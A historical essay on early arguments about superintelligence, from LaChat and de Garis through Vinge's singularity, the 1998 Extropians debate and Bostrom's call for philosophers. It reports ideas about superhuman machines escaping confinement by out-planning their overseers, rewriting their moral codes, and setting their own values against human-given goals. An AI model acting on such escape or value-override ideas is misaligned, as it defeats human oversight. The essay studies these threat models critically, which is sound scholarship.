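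LaChat wrote that ethicists "have been silent, with a few exceptions", which left people with little training in ethical theory to judge the arguments. He added that AI researchers who did discuss ethics looked at what AI might do to society, whereas he wanted to know how the experiment might affect the AI. In *The Theology of Robots*, Edmund Furse (1986) similarly expected nearly all theologians to dismiss his subject, often with scorn, although he argued that it would one day make sense.

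He started from the religious warning against playing God, and thought that people could learn from it without believing in God. It told them to be cautious about actions that might cause harm or be impossible to reverse. From medicine he took the rule "do no harm", which codes of research ethics had generally ranked above the duty to do good since the Nazi experiments on prisoners. He then argued as follows:

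1. Building a personal AI is an experiment whose result is a person.
2. It is not a treatment, because beforehand there is no patient for it to help.
3. Medical ethics presumes against experiments on people that do not benefit them.
4. The only benefit to the AI would be conscious life, and that life might include pain, severe limitations or, as with Frankenstein's monster, loneliness.
5. Nobody has good reason to think that the benefit would outweigh the risk.

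He concluded that the project was "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless a stronger reason overrides the objection.

Parents also create people without asking them. LaChat replied that humanity needs children to survive, and that long experience has taught people how to care for them before birth. He considered AI a luxury, and nobody had built a person before. His point about experience is good, but his point about survival is weaker, because the species does not need any particular couple's child, and few people think parents must justify each birth as necessary for human survival.

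LaChat also softened his verdict: he thought the experiment might be legitimate if the makers could guarantee a sound birth. This would be a demanding guarantee. He went through the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asked whether putting such an AI to work would be slavery, whether it would have a right to arms and legs, and whether it could marry and found a family.

In LaChat's argument, researchers need to know whether an experiment on a person is permissible before they begin it, because the person may suffer as soon as it succeeds. LaChat also saw that they might begin such an experiment without realising it. Consciousness could emerge unexpectedly from a sufficiently complicated system, and by then it would be too late to ask whether the experiment should go ahead.

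LaChat hardly discussed superintelligence. He mentioned the fear that our creation might eclipse us, wondered whether AI was the next stage of evolution, and quoted the historian Pamela McCorduck on the possibility that AI would lead to "the metahuman". His main argument would apply fully to a machine of ordinary human ability but not to a superintelligence that felt nothing.

He came closer to the problem of control when he asked whether an AI could be moral. He discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The law doesn't settle what a robot should do when it can only save one person by injuring another. He also suspected that a sophisticated AI might reject the principles in its program and learn its own by trial and error. Any attempt to choose its values in advance would then fail,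 but he did not pursue the idea.

### De Garis and the dominant species

De Garis based his case on a similar possibility. He used the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect, which at the extreme would be far more intelligent than humans. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), an article in *AI Magazine*, called for a world conference on the "artilect debate". A year later, he took the subject to philosophers in a paper in *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. In it, he predicted artilects within one or two human generations and expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether they or humans should be the dominant species.

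He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. Just after the announcement that scientists had split the uranium atom, he wrote, very few physicists thought hard about what life with nuclear weapons would be like. He warned that AI researchers could make the same mistake with something more dangerous than a bomb, which is "totally stupid" and controlled by people. The comparison shows that scientists can neglect the consequences of their work, but not that thinking early makes the outcome safer. Leo Szilard was one of the few physicists who foresaw a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in it, partly because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

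De Garis then argued that giving an artilect a moral code at the start would not secure its good behaviour. An artilect could redesign itself, including the top-level structures that govern the rest. It could judge lower-level changes by a higher standard, but it would have no higher standard for judging changes to the top level. In living things, changes last if they help the organism survive, and de Garis thought artilects might have to work the same way, trying random variations on themselves and keeping the successful ones. Their "moral circuits" could change in the process, and people could not check the changes, because that would take a greater than human intellect. Eventually the artilects might care no more about people than people care about mosquitoes or cattle, and might remove people when materials ran short.

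This could happen without any single large change. Suppose, for illustration, that each time an artilect redesigns itself, its moral code has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving intact. The chance that the code is still intact falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 redesigns and to below 1 per cent after 5,000. An artilect that redesigned itself every hour would complete 5,000 redesigns in about seven months.

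The calculation assumes that the artilect does nothing to protect the code. Bostrom argued that a machine judges changes by its current goals, which would give the artilect the standard de Garis thought was missing. An artilect that wanted to serve people could check each new version of itself against that aim and reject any version that had lost it. It could still miss a harmful change, so the worry remains. Competition among many artilects would worsen the problem, because the versions that spread fastest would come to dominate, whatever their makers had intended.

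De Garis also made his conclusion partly true by definition. He called it naive to expect artilects to obey, but he accepted that people would build machines that were intelligent to some degree and completely obedient. He did not count those as artilects. So people might avoid the danger by stopping at obedient machines, if they could agree to stop there.

De Garis doubted that they could, because only a world state could enforce a worldwide ban, and he thought such a state unlikely to form in the 20 to 50 years available. Each military power would argue that it could not stop in case the other side built cleverer "soldier robots", and the funding would continue until it was too late. His reasoning resembles Cade's about rivalry between nations, but concerns the earlier decision to build the machines. He thought the problem was a strong reason to set up a "skeleton world government", and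 suggested that better telecommunications and a developing world language made this less naive than it sounded.

Even if a ban existed, people might disagree about whether it should last for ever. De Garis called those who wanted artilects to evolve freely "Cosmists". They would see a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and might consider failing to do so a crime on a cosmic scale. He called their opponents "Terras", short for Terrestrialists, who wanted humans to remain dominant on Earth and would resist artilects at any cost. He expected the two parties to fight a bitter military conflict across the planet. The Cosmists could perhaps move to a distant planet and build their artilects there, but the artilects might come back, and Terran politicians might not accept that risk.

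A Cosmist and a Terra could agree about every fact, including the chance that artilects would exterminate humanity, and still disagree about whether to build them, because they disagree about how much the existence of artilects is worth compared with human life. The Cosmists' case would be much weaker if artilects were not conscious, since they would leave behind what Good called a "zombie world". If they were conscious, LaChat's questions about how to treat them would also become urgent. De Garis asked whether an artilect would accept being "terminated" after a failed experiment, but not whether terminating it would be wrong.

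### From uncertainty to a task for philosophers

De Garis called for a new branch of applied moral philosophy in his paper's abstract and again in its summary. He said it was needed because people could never be sure of advanced artilects' attitudes towards them and so could not rule out hostilities. This reason does not directly support his request, because if artilects are as unfathomable as he believed, it would be pointless to ask philosophers to predict their attitudes.

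Philosophers could, however, study what people should do while they remain uncertain. They could ask whether any risk of human extinction is acceptable for the sake of a greater successor, and whether the Cosmists may take that risk on behalf of everyone else. Philosophers can work on these questions before anyone builds an artilect, and the answers would apply to almost any design. This makes the questions better subjects for early work than a moral code for artilects, which de Garis did not expect to last.

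De Garis also needed a reason for the work to start so early. A ban is only useful if it comes before the first artilect, and governments would probably have to agree that the danger justified a ban before they negotiated one. If artilects could arrive in 20 years, that is a good reason to begin, provided a ban is possible. If military rivalry would keep the research going whatever anyone thought, philosophers could reach the right answer in time and still change nothing. In the expected-value calculation applied to Good's request, *d*, the difference the work makes, would then be close to zero. De Garis's request therefore depends heavily on his hope for a world government, which he covered in a single short paragraph.

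De Garis's names for the two parties spread. After *Wired* interviewed de Garis, Hal Finney (1997) described the dispute to the Extropians, an online mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. In a later paper, *The Artilect War*, de Garis renamed the Terras "Terrans" and described artilects as "godlike", with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. He still expected the dispute to dominate global politics, but "later this century".

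### What theologians took up

Theologians did begin to write about intelligent machines, but mostly asked what these machines implied about human beings. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes Anne Foerst, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the first theologian to argue systematically that people could benefit religiously from relationships with intelligent machines.

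In 2002 *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, published several articles on related subjects. Anne Kull argued that theologians who write about human existence must consider how far people are already cyborgs. Antje Jackelén described a possible "techno sapiens" whose future resembled religious promises about the end of time. Noreen Herzfeld wrote about AI and the image of God, and in another essay that year she compared "cybernetic immortality" with Christian resurrection. She allowed that digital technology might offer some of what religions promise, but thought its advocates' hopes conflicted with most Christian ones. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson later criticised similar hopes from a Jewish perspective.

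These writers were doing theology, and some of their work bears on what people would lose if machines replaced them, a question the Cosmists and Terras would have to answer. As Geraci and Robinson summarise it, the work does not try to settle what goals a superintelligence should have or how people could keep control of one.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) mentions superintelligence. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes it in a piece of the same name as a doctrinal note from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education. The note introduces artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do any task within the scope of human intelligence, and reports that some people think it could one day become superintelligent, while others fear these possibilities. Superintelligence had therefore reached official Catholic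 teaching by 2025, but as something other people hoped for or feared.

The Vatican's advice on timing differs from Good's and de Garis's. It acknowledges that people cannot always predict the effects of AI at the outset, and recommends that society respond as "these applications and their social impacts become clearer". This is sensible for something like medical software, where doctors can notice mistakes and correct them. But it would not be enough for a machine that people could no longer correct once its effects became clear, the case that worried Wiener and de Garis.

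The Vatican does take the possibility of human extinction seriously when discussing weapons that act without direct human intervention. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) reports that it uses the phrase "existential risk" in that discussion. This concern is close to Wiener's fear of a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack.

The note's main theological concern is what makes human intelligence special. The Vatican describes intelligence in the opening paragraph as an essential part of how God made humans in his image. *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After ‘Antiqua et Nova’* (2026), a commentary in the National Catholic Register, emphasises the note's distinction between technological power and human intelligence. Even if this distinction is correct, superintelligence could be just as dangerous, for the reason Chalmers gave in reply to Searle.

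*Antiqua et Nova* gives a more practical warning, that people may treat AI as a source of meaning and so make an idol of it. If people followed Good's idea of asking a machine to solve moral philosophy, they would be less likely to question its answer if they revered it.

### Superintelligence as apocalyptic belief

Some scholars of religion have studied the people who expect superintelligence, but not what anyone should do about it. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, named one movement "Apocalyptic AI" and traces it mainly to Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to Geraci and Robinson, the movement borrowed its structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings such as 4 Ezra and Revelation.

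In this account, believers in Apocalyptic AI divide the world into mind and body, and correspondingly into machine and biology. They feel alienated because human brains learn slowly and human bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to overcome these limits, and they hope to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. They expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life, much as some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction and the creation of a New Jerusalem.

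Geraci and Robinson cite Good as an early source of such claims and list de Garis among the movement's lesser contributors. De Garis's 1990 paper fits only in part. The Cosmists' duty to the universe resembles a religious mission, but nobody in the paper uploads a mind or escapes death, and humanity may be exterminated. Wiener fits even less well, because he told readers that the future would be an ever more demanding struggle, "not a comfortable hammock".

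A prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. The resemblance is a reason to check whether there is independent evidence for the parts that make the story satisfying, such as inevitability or a date within the believer's lifetime. Thorstad does this for the intelligence explosion in his writing on the growth of machine intelligence. The case for early work is less exposed to this criticism than Kurzweil's predictions, because it does not depend on superintelligence being certain or bringing paradise.

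Geraci and Robinson were introducing essays from a 2018 conference in Bedford, England. In one, Beth Singler argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopes and the fears in apocalyptic visions of AI. In another, Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci's own account for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism. If Ali is right, scholars also need to ask whose survival people have in mind when they talk about a threat to humanity. The same question applies to de Garis's Terras, whom he imagined defending the human species as a single group.

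## Vernor Vinge and the 1998 debate on whether the outcome can be guided

De Garis expected a war over whether to build superhuman machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought people would build them whatever anyone decided. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

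Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it, or large networks might do so together with their users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement over the previous decades.

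Vinge expected events to move very fast once machines surpassed human intelligence. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to test each change in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such tests at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He called this change the Singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world when it came.

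Vinge acknowledged that superintelligence might never arrive. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a few suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than scientists generally believe. If so, the hardware of the time might be ten billion times too weak, and engineers might fail to automate the design of better hardware. Progress would then level off.

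### Prevention, confinement and the starting conditions

Vinge thought the singularity, if it was possible, would happen even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure someone else got it first. Cade and de Garis had made similar arguments about rival states, but Vinge's also applies to companies and artists, so a treaty between governments would not be enough.

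The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. While a master spent ten seconds reading a message, the prisoner would have the equivalent of almost four months to plan the next one.

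Vinge called a machine that is only a fast human mind "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman machine would have a better kind of mind, as a person has a better kind of mind than a dog, however fast the dog thinks. His argument that a confined machine could escape applies even to a weakly superhuman one, but it assumes that the machine can communicate with the outside and that its masters act on what it tells them. They could cut off communication, but then they would get nothing from the machine.

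Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. This argument is less convincing than his case against confinement. A rule that forbids a machine to act will make it less useful, but a machine whose goals match its owners' goals does not need such a rule, and Vinge gave no reason to expect that machine to be less able.

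Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, but he thought people could still influence it. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote, comparing the singularity to an avalanche, which a small thing can set off. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

Vinge's own suggestion was "intelligence amplification", which means using machines to make people more intelligent. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better tools for group decisions, and eventually direct links to the brain. He had hoped this route would be safer, but he ended up unsure. It could create a "rather sinister elite", and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than people, who evolved over millions of years to be competitive. He was writing mainly for computer scientists and did not ask moral philosophers to study the problem.

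Vinge thought moral philosophy might not help. He expected superhuman minds to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves, and he thought ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate and changing little. He could see only "glimmerings" of an ethics for the new era. So people who wanted to choose the starting conditions would have difficulty knowing both what a choice would lead to and whether that result was good.

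### The objection from unpredictability

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's claims examined properly. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

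The most important comment for the case for early work came from Bostrom, who was then at the London School of Economics. He separated three claims that people made when they talked about the singularity:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates a mind far beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards.

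Very fast progress, superintelligence, or an unpredictable future could occur without the other two. Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complicated machines would still take people years. He also thought that fast progress and superintelligence might both arrive without making the future unpredictable.

He objected to unpredictability because of what would follow from it. The argument can be set out in three steps:

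1. People can choose an act for its effect on the later world only if they have some reason to think it makes a good result more likely.
2. If nobody can know anything about the later world, they have no such reason for any act.
3. So they cannot choose any act for its effect on that world.

If the outcome were totally unpredictable, there would be no reason to set *d*, the difference the work makes, to anything but zero in the calculation applied to Good's request, however large the stakes. Bostrom concluded that people who accepted this scepticism would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

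The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it may seem. People's acts could still make an enormous difference, as a footstep can to an avalanche, although nobody could aim them. People could also have a reason to delay the singularity, because delay would give them more years in a world they understood. Vinge had ruled out delay on other grounds, arguing that competition makes prevention impossible. So a reader has to accept both his claim about competition and his claim about unpredictability to conclude that nothing can be done.

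The second step also requires complete ignorance. If some piece of work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 41 per cent, people have a reason to do it even if they can't predict anything else. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, made a similar point in his comment. He wrote that predicting something means giving different probabilities to different futures, as people reasonably did before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election.

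Vinge himself did not treat superhuman machines as completely unpredictable. He expected them to escape confinement, thought they might exterminate humanity, and described how they would communicate. If he was entitled to these expectations, others could form expectations about which starting conditions were more dangerous.

Bostrom's later essay *The Future of Humanity* discusses another answer to the objection, from Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz. They argued that preparation requires a base of knowledge and a capacity to learn, but not accurate prediction. Like the Vatican's advice on timing, this does not work for a machine that people can no longer correct. Bostrom thought it misguided to give up on prediction altogether.

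### Bostrom's reply and the track hypothesis

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic theory to predict some of the behaviour of independent superintelligences if several competed. These predictions suggest that superintelligence is not totally unpredictable, but they would not help anyone decide what to do, since he expected the sphere to grow whatever the machine's goals were.

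His other, more useful reply was that people will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so should be able to influence their values. Advanced technology would then let the superintelligences make the world fit those values. One could therefore predict the outcome by asking what the creators will value, or try to change it by changing what they value.

Bostrom also gave an early version of his orthogonality thesis, using park benches as his example instead of the paperclips he used later. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into "the greatest possible number of park benches", though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

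Bostrom admitted that a superintelligence might have values its makers had not intended, but said this would require a serious mistake. He gave no reason to think such a mistake unlikely, and Wiener had already used "The Monkey's Paw" to show how easily it could happen. Someone might build the park-bench machine accidentally by giving a parks department's planning system a badly worded goal. Bostrom therefore showed where people could influence the outcome, but not that they would know how to.

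He built the track hypothesis on this reply. Each value that powerful people might plausibly hold when the first superintelligence appears has an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. If they valued pleasure above all, for example, the attractor would be a universe arranged to contain the most pleasure. The tracks are the courses of events that lead to these attractors.

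Bostrom had illustrated the idea before the debate in *Attractors and Values* (1997), a post to the Extropians list dated 1 February, with a story he called "somewhat ludicrous". In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, emerges with about equal probability. It uses drugs and electrodes to win converts, takes over the Earth, and then fills space with whatever it holds sacred, such as giant centrifuges turning trillions of inscribed prayers. A historian who knew which religion had won could predict the state of the distant universe without knowing what happened in between.

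He gave a three-step argument that the real future might be like this. Technology gives people more power, and better minds give them more understanding of how to use it, so the world comes to fit their desires more closely. People will also become able to reshape their everyday desires to fit their deepest ones. If influential people share only a few of these deepest desires, civilisation has only a few possible outcomes. His list of candidates included pleasure, consciousness, reproduction, and what present people would want to want. He added annihilation, which hardly anybody values but which could happen anyway.

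The last step is the weakest, as Bostrom partly acknowledged by stating it as a condition. Most people seem to value a mixture of things, such as pleasure, knowledge and freedom. If groups with different values struck a bargain, the result could be any of countless mixtures. The hypothesis also assumes that influential people want as much as possible of whatever they value, but many people would be content with enough of it.

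People can guide the outcome only if there is more than one track and their actions can affect which one events follow. In the 1997 post, Bostrom allowed that there might be only one. He wrote that if every civilisation we could turn ours into shared a similar fate, we would be powerless to change the world in the long run.

In a July post, *Re: After the Singularity*, Bostrom (1997) wrote that one could argue that the future would depend on the deepest desires of influential people in the society that develops the first superintelligence. On this view, the chance to act ends when someone creates that machine, and the most useful work before then is on what those people want. This gives moral philosophy a much clearer role than it had in Vinge's essay. It also makes waiting dangerous, because nobody can be sure who those people will be.

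### What small minds can know about large ones

Vinge expected ignorance because he thought people would understand their successors about as well as a goldfish understands people. Several participants accepted a comparison like this but disagreed about what it implies.

Hal Finney, the programmer who had told the list about de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, used an analogy with insects to argue that people might draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds whose thoughts were far beyond them. In the first post in Hanson's selection from the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he wrote that asking whether insects understand humans is not a fair test, because insects probably do not understand anything. But a butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world in which large animals are threats, and the model works well enough when the animal is a person.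 Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches also thrive among humans without knowing what a human is.

This answers the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one. But evolution produced the butterfly's instincts over millions of generations, by killing the butterflies that lacked them. People would not get repeated attempts if the first superintelligence was also their last chance to learn. They would be better placed in one respect than Finney's insects, which have no influence over what humans want, because people would design the first superhuman minds.

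Hanson criticized the comparison with goldfish. He thought they fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already have sciences of the mind. People might need new concepts to understand a cleverer mind, but he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain these to them. Groups of people also understand things that no individual does. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, argued that a clear-thinking person could grasp anything a superhuman mind could, given enough time and data. The time condition is important because a machine that thinks a million times faster than people may finish acting before anyone understands its plan.

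Nielsen gave an example of something people can learn about superintelligence in advance. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. The proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so someone could have found it about sixty years earlier. It holds for every machine that obeys quantum mechanics, including any future superintelligence. This is good evidence that work done beforehand can apply to machines nobody has yet designed. But Nielsen admitted that such limits are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether people could say much about how politics or the economy would change.

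Two commentators worried more about how the idea of an unknowable future affected people. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, distinguished three versions of the singularity. People might turn into something unknowable, progress might pass its fastest point and begin to slow, or there might be a date beyond which nobody can predict. He thought the first was the most dangerous because people found it so overwhelming. It left them feeling helpless, and many discussions ended with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as a believer might end one by calling something the will of God.

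Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book *The Spike* had introduced the subject to general readers, warned that if people put off the analysis because it was too frightening or too silly, "we'll lose the chance to keep our hands on the ..." He asked for hard thinking and public dialogue instead of reverence. This was a case for early work, but he did not show that people had any control to lose. For that, he needed an argument like Bostrom's about values.

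Bostrom (1997) had raised the same worry about awe a year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon", so that "singularity" could mean the rapid change itself, and hoped this would make people less likely to close their minds. He mentioned that Drexler had warned against the same habit in an after-dinner speech at an Extropian conference.

Yudkowsky's 1998 comment presented a different problem for anyone who wanted to guide the outcome, because it implied that people should leave the choice of values to the machine. He was confident that the singularity would happen and would be good, and he thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what was ultimately right. He therefore opposed giving an AI fixed goals such as serving humans. He also thought it might come to interpret "serve" or "humans" in unforeseen ways. His position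 was close to Good's idea of delegation, but without Good's hesitation. He later abandoned much of it.

### Whether rapid growth had been shown

By 7 September, Hanson thought Vinge had mostly conceded the point about unknowability. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) named timing as the central remaining issue.

He had argued in his comment, as Thorstad later did, that improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further years of schooling bring smaller gains. Average intelligence test scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet hardware was not improving any faster, because the design problems had become harder too. He added that a faster mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises the world's output once but does not permanently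 speed up its growth.

On the list, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over 100,000 years while human brains ran at the same speed. Processors had also become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a noticeable difference. Their total power might soon exceed that of all human brains, and new ideas might then leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson granted that total computing power might be the right thing to measure, but he calculated a doubling perhaps every two years and was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

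Yudkowsky had published an argument for what Chalmers later called a speed explosion. Hanson tested its assumption, that more thinking power shortens the time between doublings, against history. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in efficiency had not shrunk to match. Nor would anyone expect that time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, not as a forecast. He still thought that once technology could improve intelligence, further progress would depend on the progress already made.

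Neither of them had direct evidence, because nobody had built a machine that could do this research. Hanson was right that the enthusiasts had not shown what they claimed. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, posted on 18 September, Hanson (1998) asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had passed editorial review. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again at length in 2008.

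Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, allowed that explosive growth might come. He modelled economies with a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends suggested that the change to the fast mode was about a century and a half away.

If Hanson's date was right, people had far more time to prepare than Vinge thought. But slower growth might make it harder to guide the outcome in the way Bostrom described. The philosopher Max More argued in his comment that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Sandberg thought that no small group was likely to get far ahead of everybody else in every field, and noted that even with the atomic bomb, the United States had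 not been able to prevent others from building one. If they were right, the first superintelligence would be one powerful agent among many. Its makers' values would matter much less, and anyone hoping to guide the outcome would need to influence a whole economy.

Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, welcomed that prospect and wanted people to work towards it. He hoped for a future of many independent agents who cooperated without coercion. His programme of work was the most specific in the comments, and called for research on contracts, secure communication, multi-agent systems and other subjects while the future was still at a "sensitive formative stage".

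### Vinge's answers

Vinge answered every commentator and reduced his position to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also explained that he did not expect anything to become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it refers to a place at which a simple, smooth model fails.

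The weaker claim removes the logical objection, because if people will merely understand less about the future, they can still have reasons to prefer some acts to others. Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would make decisions using extraordinarily good intuition supplied by the unconscious parts. People could imagine such a mind, because most of what happens in their own minds is also unconscious.

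Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used unknowability to stop discussion. Vinge replied without rebuking them. He said that he liked speculating about superhuman minds, and that if there was a "soft take-off" (a gradual transition), "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". A gradual transition would let people check their guesses and act on them. Thinking beforehand would be even more important for a sudden one, provided any of it applied, because people would have no time to think once it began. Vinge expected a sudden transition but hoped for a gradual one, which he considered much safer.

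He also described the case that frightened him most, a sudden transition during an arms race. In this case, two states each believe that whoever achieves superintelligence first will win permanently. They spy on each other with steadily better technology, the race comes down to its last hours, and both take very large risks. He thought this might lead to extinction.

Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why this had been obvious all along. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he made up for the purpose, and which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this law, a millionfold improvement in hardware would improve software only twice as much as a thousandfold improvement. He suggested watching how programmers built large systems.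 He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept engineering them step by step, but would expect the singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods more like biology.

On 16 September Vinge ranked the possibilities for the list. He put a very sudden transition spread across many small computers first, and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage such complicated software. Slower routes followed. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle", giving up. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis that others could test, and now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), had told Hanson he was asking about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky argued that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, so they should examine the event rather than Vinge's opinion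 of it.

Hanson's disappointment was fair, since Vinge did not defend his dates or his expected speed in any detail. But Vinge was more careful about his own motives than most of the participants. Replying to Yudkowsky, he said that the strong emotional pull he felt towards the comment was a reason to be suspicious of it. He wrote that many successful ideologies have claimed, truly or not, that something is both good and inevitable. He still thought such a claim might sometimes be true, and that people should compare their scenarios with events as they unfolded.

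### The Extropians list as a historical source

The participants included Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who later had a large part in these debates. Vinge's contributions reached the list through Hanson. Hanson invited Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but the invitations are not evidence that either man joined or read the discussion.

Sources disagree about which posts from before 1998 the public may see. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the list began in 1991, and subscribers had agreed to keep discussions from before 1998 private. He collected the posts he could find from 1998 onwards. Wei Dai, who put a copy of the archive online, asked why it also contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and the answer was "I probably got the year wrong." Some of the earlier material is public, including Bostrom's posts from 1997. Perhaps the agreement covered only the first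 few years, but the exchange does not establish this.

A dated post can show that somebody had an idea by a certain day, but the idea may be older, since the public copy of the archive is missing about the first five years and members also talked at conferences and in private. Drexler's after-dinner warning, for example, appears in the archive only because Bostrom happened to mention it. The posts also don't show how many people read them or whether they changed anyone's mind.

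Hanson's selection needs similar care. He chose fifteen posts from two weeks of discussion, and he was a main participant in the argument. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a shorter version published in the book *The Transhumanist Reader*, lists eight of the original thirteen commentators. Yudkowsky, who held the opposite view to Nielsen on prediction, is not among them, so someone who had read only the book could easily underestimate how much the participants disagreed.

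The list is still a valuable check on texts that their authors kept revising. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) asked philosophers to take up such questions. The essay is first dated 9 April 1997, and he revised it that October and on 19 September 1998, the day before Hanson's discussion closed, so a passage in it could come from any of the three versions. But Bostrom's post of July 1997 refers readers to the essay's section on values and attractors, so that section must already have existed in some form.

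## Nick Bostrom's proposal for a philosophy of superintelligence, 1997 to 2003

Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student, posted *Predictions from Philosophy?* on his website in April 1997, with the subtitle "How philosophers could make themselves useful". He wanted philosophers to make forecasts, whereas de Garis wanted moral philosophers to judge whether anyone should build artilects. Bostrom thought the hardest questions about technology, some of which concerned the survival of intelligent life, drew on so many sciences that specialists left them to politicians and the popular press. He wanted a few first-rate minds to become polymaths who would learn the basics of every relevant science and work out their combined implications.

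### Why he asked philosophers

Bostrom gave three reasons for turning to philosophers. First, new sciences had developed within philosophy because philosophers were free to study anything that interested them, and the study of superintelligence could do the same until it became a separate field. Second, philosophers' training in analysis and clarifying concepts was a good foundation for the scientific knowledge a polymath would have to add. Third, some classical philosophical problems surprisingly affected what people should expect to happen.

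The best reason to involve philosophers is that they had already spent years on the classical problems. Freedom and analytical training are weaker reasons because they aren't unique to philosophers. Economists and mathematicians also learn to analyze arguments, and in the 1998 debate about Vinge, some of the best arguments came from Hanson, an economist, and Finney, a programmer.

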